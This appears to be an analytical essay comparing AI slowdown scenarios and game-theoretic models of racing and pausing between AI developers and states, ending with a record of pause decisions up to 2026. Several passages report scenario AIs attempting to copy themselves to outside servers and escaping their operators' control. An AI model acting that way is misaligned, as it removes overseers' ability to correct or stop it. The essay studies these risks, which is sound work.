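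The British set has more politics in it but treats pace the same way. For the first version in 2023, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each. Of the 32 possible combinations, it kept the 13 that were coherent, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 edition treats job losses and adoption as separate uncertainties, for a total of six, and has rewritten stories.

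AI progress slows after 2028 in two of these scenarios. In "Slow Burn" the causes are scarce compute, limits to current model designs and too little specialised data. In "Open Frontier" a conflict disrupts the supply of chips, though slowing AI was presumably not its purpose.

Cooperation between countries has almost no effect on pace in the British set. "Augmented Growth" has the highest cooperation score and "Transformation Economy" the lowest, yet AI scores 3 out of 5 for capability in both, and the descriptions of what it can do are nearly identical. AI reaches that level by 2030 in "Augmented Growth" and from 2029 in "Transformation Economy". The effect is small partly because the cooperation scale doesn't include agreements to stop or limit capability. At its cooperative end, countries agree on common standards for governing AI but still compete.

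The Government Office for Science had a good reason for leaving British policy out. Officials use the stories to test their own proposals, and a story that already contained a policy would be a poor test of it. But the office also assumes, in all five stories, that neither regulation nor public backlash has prevented the events described. That goes further than leaving out British policy, because it also limits what other governments can do, and they do act in the stories. In "Take-Off", for example, Washington merges the leading American companies into a public-private partnership, and it could just as well have negotiated a pause with Beijing.

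"Take-Off" contains a moment much like the branch point in *AI 2027*. A leaked memo suggests that the leading AI tried to copy itself to an outside server, and people dismiss the concern because they are racing China. Unlike *AI 2027*, "Take-Off" has no committee vote and no alternative ending that shows what would have happened if they had taken the concern seriously.

### An accident, a war and a failed gamble

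CFG's *The future of AI* arranges its five main scenarios by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. The scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) differ in both technology and politics.

In the Plateau scenario, companies run out of good training data, and then investors stop funding them. In 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, stakes everything on a training run with five times more compute than any public model has used. In one ending the new model is only slightly better, AI shares crash, and people spend the next years putting existing systems to good use. In the other the run succeeds. A rival releases a comparable model four months later, a research collective breaks its safeguards, and hackers use the unrestricted versions for a wave of cyberattacks. FrontierAI makes the same decision in both endings, and the story branches on whether the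 technology works, which none of the characters control.

In Big AI, regulatory uncertainty slows the growth of models from about 2027 without stopping it. Diplomacy is the clearest case of a chosen slowdown. An accident called the Nova Breach, which CFG dates to late 2027 in one place and 2028 in another, leads to much slower growth in training compute, and the automation of AI research continues cautiously. Automation stays on a controlled path in the ending called "Licensed Utopia", while in "Unstable Pause" competition restarts the growth.

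Arms Race follows the same course as Diplomacy until 2027, when a state-backed training run pushes AI research forward. In one of its endings, "Hot War", an invasion of Taiwan disrupts the supply of chips and causes a slowdown that neither side wanted. Diplomacy and Arms Race are the closest in CFG's set to the two endings of *AI 2027*, because the two scenarios have similar technology until their politics diverge.

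The numbers CFG attached to its stories fit this pattern. Training compute starts out growing 2.5-fold a year in the Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. If those rates held for five years, compute would grow about 100-fold in the Plateau and 525-fold in Take-off. Diplomacy and Arms Race both start at 3.25-fold and differ mostly because of later events. But CFG derived these rates from the stories, using the 3.4-fold growth in *AI 2027* as one reference, so they reflect what the team had in mind and don't independently test it.

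The choice of factors limits which decisions can matter. CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine. Two of those are government decisions about pace: whether America and China both launch huge projects to outrun each other, and whether countries sign a binding agreement to limit AI. The team dropped a factor in which a company crosses a danger threshold that should make it stop under its own safety policy, because the team wasn't sure the company would stop. The doubt is fair, but dropping the factor removed a decision by a single company, like OpenBrain's, from the main list.

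CFG also discarded every combination in which America and China race while AI can't yet speed up AI research, because the team thought governments wouldn't treat AI as a top security priority until it could. As a result, the set can't include a government that races because it mistakenly believes a breakthrough is near.

CFG's definition leaves more room for choice because it counts AI research as automated once AI could speed it up enough, even if nobody uses it that way. A scenario can therefore include an AI that could automate research but that a government has forbidden companies to use for it, which would make the pace of AI a policy outcome in the sense used here.

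### What each kind of set can tell a minister about a pause

Barnett and Scher's scenarios would help a minister considering a two-year pause see who would have to agree, what inspectors would need to monitor and which dangers might shrink. They would be a poor guide to how much good the pause would do, because they assume that AI would otherwise keep advancing quickly. If progress was about to stall anyway, the pause would prevent much less. CFG similarly treats alignment as less critical in worlds where AI never automates its own research.

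The OECD's scenarios would help the minister prepare for different speeds of progress but couldn't show the effect of the pause. In the stalled scenario, AI has the same abilities in 2030 whether companies ran out of data or governments banned new training runs, but what happens next could be very different. A ban could build up an overhang of unused chips and untested methods, while a shortage of good ideas would not. The scenarios also stop in 2030, too early to show most of the consequences of a pause that began in 2029.

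In the British set, slow progress can still be dangerous. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" have the same capability score, but "Open Frontier" has serious cyberattacks, AI systems that escape their operators' control and far more layoffs. An important reason is that models anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best private ones. The Government Office for Science also suggests that slower progress could help China overtake America and leave institutions unprepared for a later breakthrough. A deliberate pause might have the same effects, unless it also covered those behind the leaders and governments used the time to prepare.

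CFG's set gives the minister the widest range of causes, including accidents, wars and failed investments. But most of its stories differ from each other in several ways at once, so a reader can't tell how much of a better outcome comes from the slowdown and how much from easier alignment or fewer competitors.

The minister would also want probabilities, since a pause is worth more if fast progress is likely. CFG, the OECD team and the Government Office for Science declined to give probabilities for their scenarios. The AI Futures Project publishes estimates, while Barnett and Scher give only risk ratings.

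Agreement between the sets is weaker evidence than it might seem, because many of the same people worked on them. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Tom Davidson, Hobbs and Docherty all advised CFG. Hobbs and Docherty also wrote the OECD paper, and Hobbs advised on the British scenarios. The sets may agree because the evidence supports the same conclusions, or because their contributors have been reading one another's drafts.

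Four stories would come closer to answering the minister's question than any of these sets. AI progress would be fast in two stories and slow in the other two. Governments would pause in one fast story and one slow story, and everything else would be as similar as possible. CFG's 512 combinations include pairs that differ only in whether countries sign an agreement, but the team merged variations that didn't change the overall narrative, to keep the set short enough for policymakers.

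## Why rivals race or slow down together

A minister who orders a pause controls only the developers at home. If a rival abroad keeps going, the pause delays frontier AI only until the rival passes the point where the leader stopped. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent catches up within about two months after OpenBrain slows down. A slowdown therefore lasts only if rivals slow down too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can help work out when they would. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

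### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

Suppose two countries each choose between racing and developing more slowly, with time for safety work. One of them will reach artificial general intelligence first, which is worth 10 to that country and 2 to the other. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, it has a three-in-four chance. If either country races, both are also exposed to a possible catastrophe, with an expected loss of 1 to each. Each cell gives Country 1's payoff, then Country 2's.

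| Expected cost of catastrophe: 1 | Country 2 slows | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 slows | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Country 2 slows, Country 1 gets 7 by racing and 6 by slowing. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 5, though both would get 6 if they slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a second case, the expected loss from catastrophe rises to 4 and everything else stays the same.

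| Expected cost of catastrophe: 4 | Country 2 slows | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 slows | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Country 1 races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A country that races alone now earns 4, less than the 6 it earns when both slow down, so neither country gains by breaking a joint slowdown. But if Country 2 races, Country 1 still does better by racing too. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both countries slow down and one in which both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

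The numbers are illustrative, but the rules are those that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of RAND, set out in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They write A for the value of being first, B for the value of being second, x for the chance that a country that slows still beats one that races, and c for the expected cost of catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

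(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a stag hunt if the left side is smaller than c. The left side is what a country gains by racing alone, before it counts the danger. Here it is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If a catastrophe would cost each country 40, the game changes when its probability passes 5%.

Slowing down is never the better choice against a rival that races, however large c becomes, because the rival's racing already creates the danger and c cancels out of the comparison. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players likewise race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". The RAND model's result depends on two racers being no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add to the risk, in which case dropping out would reduce it.

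They also let the game run in rounds, where p is the chance that a round passes without artificial general intelligence. While they wait, countries earn ordinary returns from AI. A joint slowdown is then stable if

(1 − p) ÷ p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < the extra ordinary return per round from slowing together instead of racing alone

In the first table the bracket equals 1. If the breakthrough has a 10% chance of arriving each round, slowing together has to earn at least 0.11 more per round than racing alone for the slowdown to hold. At 50%, it has to earn at least 1 more. In the second table the bracket is −2, so the slowdown holds even if racing alone earns up to 0.22 more per round at 10%, or up to 2 more at 50%. Believing the breakthrough is close therefore makes a slowdown harder to maintain when countries care mostly about the prize, and easier when they care mostly about the danger.

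### How much trust a slowdown needs

In a stag hunt, slowing is the better choice for each side only if it is confident enough that the other will slow too. In the second table, Country 1 should slow if it thinks Country 2 is more than 50% likely to slow. The required confidence is 2 ÷ c, where c is the expected cost, so it falls to 10% when the expected cost is 20.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) base *The Manhattan Trap* on this point. They grant the racers' premises, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive, but argue that these premises make a race extremely dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished. A jump in capability large enough to defeat a nuclear power would also be hard to control, and the few people in charge of such a system could take over their own country. In their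 example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0 (interpreting their table to match their text). With those payoffs, a state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back, so inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough.

They also give an example in which a state still builds. America thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance of China building one if it holds back. It considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control, so building looks safer, with a 10% chance of disaster instead of 20%. The result depends on treating the two disasters as equally bad. If China also had a 10% chance of losing control, America should hold back once it considers losing control more than 2.25 times as bad as being dominated. Even if America considers them equally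 bad, holding back would be safer under an agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms treaties are rare because inspections open enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI because it would need the very largest data centres. They concede that this would change if developers could train such a system across many small sites or with much less compute.

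*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that if losing control is k times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of losing control passes 1 ÷ (1 + k). That threshold is 50% if the two are equal, 10% if losing control is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post replies to Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison because a country can own bombs without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so the side that waited can't retaliate. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%, which follows from the formula only if doom is no worse than victory is good. One reader pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value victory nearly that highly.

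Ash's fear of losing still matters, because it raises the trust each side needs before holding back. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20% and k is 9. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it is at least 44% sure its rival will too. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, it needs to be at least 62% sure.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question how much a country gains by winning the race. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which joint restraint is worth 3 to each country, joint racing 2, and racing alone 4. They then lower joint racing to 1 to account for catastrophic risks, and racing alone to 3 because a small lead may not let a country dominate anyone, and rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But with these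 numbers a country still loses nothing by racing, since it does equally well if its rival holds back and better if its rival races. The argument works if racing alone is worth a little less than 3. The catastrophic risks would justify that lower value, because a country racing alone faces them too.

### A leader and a follower

The two players have been equal so far, but in *AI 2027* OpenBrain is ahead. The earliest formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), also covered leads. In it, several teams choose how much safety to give up in order to finish first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the rule: each team's score is its capability minus its safety, where safety is the probability of avoiding disaster, and the highest score wins. If two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and the weaker one abandons safety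 entirely, the stronger can keep a safety level of just under 0.3 and still win, which leaves about a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.6 instead of 0.3, the chance would be about 40%. More teams, and more enmity between them, can increase the danger.

In that model a disaster pays everyone 0, so it can't be worse than total defeat by a rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove this limit. Their two players, the Frontrunner and the Laggard, each either race or pause, and five quantities decide the outcome:

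- Δ (delta) is the capability gap, which combines compute, research progress and national wealth. It is 0 when the two are level.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, measured against a safe win. It can be above 1, and both players pay it.
- σ (sigma) is uncertainty over whether superintelligence is possible and what it takes. A low σ makes the stronger player almost certain to win.
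- s is safety, the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a player that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

If both make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A player that races against one that pauses gets a boost of (1 − s) ÷ σ. Write Q for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A player will keep to a joint pause if

C ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−boost)) × Q − 1

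and will pause even against a rival that races if

C ≥ sW ÷ (1 − s) × (e^(boost) − 1) × Q − 1

With two equal players (Q = 0.5), W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the boost is 1.5. The first threshold for C is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6, and the second is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9. Both players race if C is below 1.6. Between the two thresholds the game is a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each player pauses whatever the other does. Pausing alone requires such a high C because it reduces the risk only slightly. Two racers run a 15% risk of losing control. If one pauses, the other wins 82% of the time, so the risk falls only to about 12%, while the pauser's chance of winning drops from 50% to 18%.

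The table applies the same formulas to other cases.

| Case | Keeps to a joint pause if C is above | Pauses against a racing rival if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Frontrunner with a lead of Δ = 0.2 | Always | 1.4 |
| Laggard behind by Δ = 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

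A smaller prize or a less predictable race makes pausing easier. A gap between the players affects them in opposite ways. The Frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both did the same thing, so it has little to gain from racing. The Laggard's best chance is for the Frontrunner to pause. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. In Stafford and Trager's (2022) model, when the rewards are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. They propose a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares others, much as *AI 2040* offers China access to American research.

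Two features of Roussel and colleagues' formulas make a pause look easier than it would be. First, one player always wins, so σ measures how much luck decides the race but leaves out the possibility that nobody can build a superintelligence. Second, when both players pause, one of them still gets a safe win, so their "pause" is closer to developing superintelligence with perfect safety and no delay than to stopping.

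### When cheating comes to light late

In Roussel and colleagues' model, players choose once, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) can change speed at any moment and react to each other. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above that level, there is a risk λ (lambda) per unit of time of a disaster that ends all profits for both firms. This risk stays the same or rises as that firm gets further ahead. Only the leading firm's position affects the risk, so one firm that races forever creates as much danger as two.

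Pacing means that both firms advance at speed g, right along the safety threshold. This is a slowdown. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β, which is smaller than α. Firms discount future profits at rate r. Three results follow, where λ is the constant risk equivalent to the whole racing path:

- If λ < (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
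- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- If λ > (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

A racer exceeds the safe speed by 1 − g. The extra profit growth is (α − β)(1 − g) when both firms race and α(1 − g) when only one does. Firms can pace if the danger outweighs the first figure, and a firm won't race even against a rival that does if the danger outweighs the second.

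Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. These values put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and the example uses a risk equivalent to 0.9, which falls between them. A firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races at once. Slowing down alone gives the firm a short safe interval, but it loses its lead. If the rival would also slow down, the firm earns more by slowing down than by racing.

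The firms can hold each other to a slowdown only if they can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L, the time between a firm developing a model internally and the rival seeing it. A firm that breaks the deal races unseen for L, and its rival races from then on. By that time the cheat has a lasting lead of (1 − g)L. If the risk is constant beyond the threshold, the value of cheating simplifies to

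B(L) = 1/a − (1/a − 1/b) × e^(−aL), where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ

and the value of pacing is 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)). In the middle region, pacing holds if and only if L is no longer than L*, the lag at which the two values are equal. With the numbers above and a constant risk of 0.9, a is 2.4, b is 2.9 and pacing is worth 0.4.

| Lag L | Value of cheating | Value of pacing | Does pacing hold? |
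|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.400 | Yes |
| 0.61 (L*) | 0.400 | 0.400 | Just |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 | No |

Firms can tolerate a longer lag when the danger is greater. L*, the longest lag at which pacing can hold, is 0 at a risk of 0.5, about 0.09 at 0.6 and 0.61 at 0.9. At a risk of 1 or more, pacing can hold at any lag. These figures don't give a deadline, because the length of a time unit depends on how steeply firms discount profits. At a risk of 0.9, L* is about seven months if one unit is a year, but that implies a discount rate of 300% a year. At a more ordinary 30% a year, one unit is ten years and L* is about six years.

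Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms gain from letting outsiders such as METR monitor their internal research, since this shortens the lag. The case for monitoring is probably stronger than their model implies. In the model, hidden systems bring neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys them, and no firm can exceed a fixed maximum speed. In *AI 2027*, the hidden system is dangerous before it is deployed and speeds up research on its successor, so a lead built in secret would keep growing after the rival found out.

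### Deterrence by sabotage

Firms in that model can only punish a cheat by racing, but states have other means. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, a state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and threatens its rivals, or loses control and endangers everyone. Rivals lose in both cases, so they would threaten to sabotage the project first. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney) lists the means as cyberattacks on data centres and even strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that training needs.

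This partly answers Ash. Nobody can retaliate after a rival's superintelligence is running, but deterrence works earlier, while the project is still only a data center. In the first payoff table, racing alone earned 7 and slowing together earned 6, so any threat that lowers a lone racer's average payoff by more than 1 removes the incentive to race alone. A 25% chance of losing 5, which is an average loss of 1.25, would be enough.

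Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a deterrence regime would last, partly because better algorithms gradually reduce the need for the large data centres that rivals can attack. If companies learn to resist hacking and covert sabotage, missiles are the only threat left. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a superintelligence there. The regime also fails if one government doesn't know or believe that the others would attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study, because an open race also risks nuclear war and they can't say which risk is larger.

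In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. If they are right, governments will be in a deterrence regime whether or not they choose one, but they can still decide whether to prepare for it with measures that make it more stable.

### Two players, known payoffs, single minds

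Nearly all these models have two players, but more players make a slowdown harder. If each rival is 90% likely to hold back, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two rivals and 59% with five. The variant of *AI 2027* with three American companies a month apart illustrates the same difficulty.

The models also assume that the players agree about the danger. Suppose Country 1 puts the expected cost of catastrophe at 4 and Country 2 puts it at 1. Country 2 races whatever Country 1 does, and Country 1, knowing this, races too, so the less worried country determines the outcome. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to later work, and argue that expert warnings, polls and new government institutes show the perceived cost rising. But public alarm in one country may not change what another country's leaders believe.

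Armstrong and colleagues found that the more teams know about each other, the greater the danger, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that transparency makes a slowdown easier. The results differ because the players learn different things and have different chances to respond. Armstrong's teams choose once, so when a team learns its rival is close behind and cuts safety, nobody can respond. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, so a firm that sees its rival cheat can stop cooperating. Real inspections could have both effects, because an inspector who checks that a rival is keeping to a deal may also reveal how close the rival is in the race.

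States and companies don't act as single people, either. Roussel and colleagues note that an American party in power plays its own game every four years, which can reward short-term choices that are bad for the country. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation may have nobody in a position to stop a project, even if most people in it would like to. Its test for real control requires a named person with the authority to stop, and a stop that the organisation has used or at least tested. A company that fails this test may keep racing in a stag hunt even when its rival has slowed, although game theorists assume that a player who prefers to slow down can do so.

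### What the models imply for the AI 2027 vote

OpenBrain's executives argue as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, since DeepCent is two months behind and will keep going. In the RAND model they would be right to race even in a stag hunt, because slowing down is never the better choice against a committed racer. But that model treats the danger as the same whether one side races or both do, and whichever side wins. In *AI 2027* the immediate danger is OpenBrain's own model, and whether the winner is safe matters most. Roussel and colleagues' model fits this better, and it supports the safety team more than the RAND model does.

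OpenBrain is the Frontrunner there. If its advantage in compute and time amounts to Δ = 0.2, it should slow down even against a racing DeepCent once the committee puts C above about 1.4, and it would still win 62% of the time. DeepCent wouldn't slow down too unless it put C above 3.6. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain slows down, DeepCent keeps racing, and OpenBrain wins. A committee member who puts C at 1.2 should vote to continue, while one who puts it at 1.5 should vote to slow down, so a small difference in judgement could reverse a 6–4 vote. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seems worse.

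In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even firms that would otherwise pace each other keep racing once capability is far beyond the safety threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and the risk would continue meanwhile. By October 2027 OpenBrain's models are far ahead of its ability to check them. If OpenBrain behaved like the model's profit-maximising firms, it would have been easier to slow in the spring.

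Evidence about misalignment also helps more if both sides have it. The leaked memo raises Washington's estimate of the expected harm from a catastrophe, but a joint slowdown needs Beijing to revise its own estimate too. In the race ending, Beijing does so and offers a treaty to pause, but the President turns it down. Under Roussel and colleagues' formula, a Frontrunner with OpenBrain's lead has no reason to refuse, whatever value it puts on C, because it would probably still win after a joint pause. But a real treaty to stop would take away the win as well as the danger, and the formula leaves out that loss.

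## What decision-makers have chosen so far

Models of racing take each player's payoffs as given and work out the best move. They don't predict what people will do when the evidence is unclear, a rival is close behind and they have to decide quickly. Role-played crises give some idea, as does the history of technologies that scientists or governments held back. The most relevant evidence is what AI companies and governments have decided since 2023. That record grew a great deal in 2026, when OpenAI halted training twice and Anthropic postponed a training run.

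### Role-played crises

Intelligence Rising is a strategy game in which teams play governments and technology companies that all want to build transformative AI. It began in 2018 as a free-form role-play and gained stricter rules the next year. Its designers had run 30 events by the time they described it in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). A typical session has four teams, such as the United States, China, OpenAI and DeepSeek, which act and negotiate in rounds for four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that they had tried hard to make it shorter but that shorter versions don't work.

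*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent party put structured questions to the three lead facilitators, who reported that races made the simulated world less stable and that cooperation between countries was crucial to reducing the risk of catastrophe. They also said that teams struggled to reconcile the interests of companies with those of their countries.

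This fits a stag hunt, but the findings rest on the facilitators' experience, so they describe recurring patterns and don't establish how often players race. The 43 games also aren't independent tests, because the same few people ran them. If the rules rewarded racing too much, that flaw probably affected most of the games.

The players differ from real decision-makers in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The designers invite people with a background in developing or regulating AI, and their slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, say the game will help players pre-empt problems. Players who expect problems are likely to be cautious. But every team starts the game wanting transformative AI, so players who propose stopping are going against their role.

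Players in a game have no money at stake, whereas a real executive who stops training still has to pay for the chips. Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. Players also don't face elections, shareholders or employees who might leave for a rival.

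Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on the AI Futures Project's exercises when they drafted *AI 2027*, so the committee's vote in that story isn't independent evidence of what players do. Such exercises are better for finding decisions that planners have overlooked, which was one of the aims that the designers of Intelligence Rising set out in 2019. They also aimed to promote shared visions of beneficial AI, which is reasonable for a teaching game but makes it less useful for predicting behaviour.

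### Pauses in earlier technologies

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments in gene splicing, a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms. These included inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents didn't happen.

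This was a real pause in capability work, though it covered only some experiments. It lasted seven months if counted to the Asilomar conference, or almost two years if counted to the guidelines. Conditions were unusually favourable for a pause, because few laboratories could do the work, public money paid for most of it, and no company had a product that depended on it. Scientists who waited risked losing credit for a discovery, which matters a great deal to them but is a weaker pressure than a country's fear of falling behind an enemy. The organisers also had a specific purpose for the pause, since they needed a few months to write safety rules.

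Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison for an AI deal between governments. In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised, Kokotajlo accepted that the non-proliferation treaty resembles Plan A, because in both cases the leading power restrains itself to get a deal. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and about nine have it now. But the treaty mostly restrained countries without nuclear weapons. The Soviet arsenal kept growing until about 1986, sixteen years after the treaty took effect. An AI agreement on that model would stop new countries from joining the race but wouldn't stop those already in it.

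Kokotajlo pointed to two other differences. A country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident, but he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on their makers under current conditions. A president also can't use a nuclear arsenal to become a dictator at home, but could use a superintelligence that way. A leader who accepts these differences has more reason to hold back from AI than from bombs.

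He prefers a comparison with the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials who had recently been enemies planned operations together every day. They didn't trust each other, and Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project throughout. The comparison helps show what inspections might look like in practice, with hundreds of officials in constant contact, but it is a weaker guide to whether the two countries would start cooperating. The wartime allies had a common enemy that was already attacking them, and their cooperation faded soon after they beat it.

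The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is closer to what a verified slowdown would need. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, and over the next few years they destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019. But the two countries were giving up weapons they already had, which inspectors could count, and that is easier to check than a promise not to invent something.

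Restraint failed badly with biological weapons. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth in 1992.

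People who fear a covert AI project have the Soviet biological weapons programme in mind, and it supports their concern about cheating. But the United States didn't restart its own programme, and the Soviet advantage never proved decisive, because Washington could rely on its nuclear weapons. A country can stay out of a race if losing would do it little harm. Governments that think the first superintelligence will determine who rules the world won't believe they can safely stay out of an AI race, whatever inspectors find.

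### The 2023 letter

The table lists the main decisions about AI from 2023 to December 2026.

| Date | Decision | Effect on pace | Effect on release or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asks for a six-month pause | None visible | None |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | None at once, but a future pause becomes less likely | None |
| June 2026 | US government bars foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | None directly | Fewer people can use them |
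| July and September 2026 | OpenAI halts training | Slows one company for some weeks | Probably delays some models |
| September 2026 | The heads of the biggest laboratories call for a slower pace | None directly | None |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | None directly | Cancels a release |
| September 2026 | Bill in Congress to ban superintelligence | None, since it isn't law | None |
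| November 2026 | Paris Call | None | Promises some outside testing |
| November 2026 | Anthropic discloses a delayed training run and a 14-day wait | Small | One model arrives later |

The open letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. No leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, launched a new AI company, xAI, that July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. So the leading company may, for a while, have been doing roughly what the letter asked without having decided to slow down,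 because large training runs have natural gaps between them. Outsiders would have had trouble telling such a gap from a deliberate pause.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the 2023 proposal was a mistake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that it "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment at that time to doing psychology experiments on bacteria, but thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong.

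That is a good argument about alignment research, which needs capable models to study. It is less convincing about everything else a slowdown needs, such as monitoring technology, laws and treaties, because none of that work requires a dangerous model to study. Governments that had started it in 2023 would have had more options three years later.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to stop even if its competitors did not. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. Amodei had made a related argument in January in a 38-page essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". As Quartz summarised it, the essay warned that AI is so valuable that nobody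 in the race can be relied on to slow it down, even if the risks are enormous.

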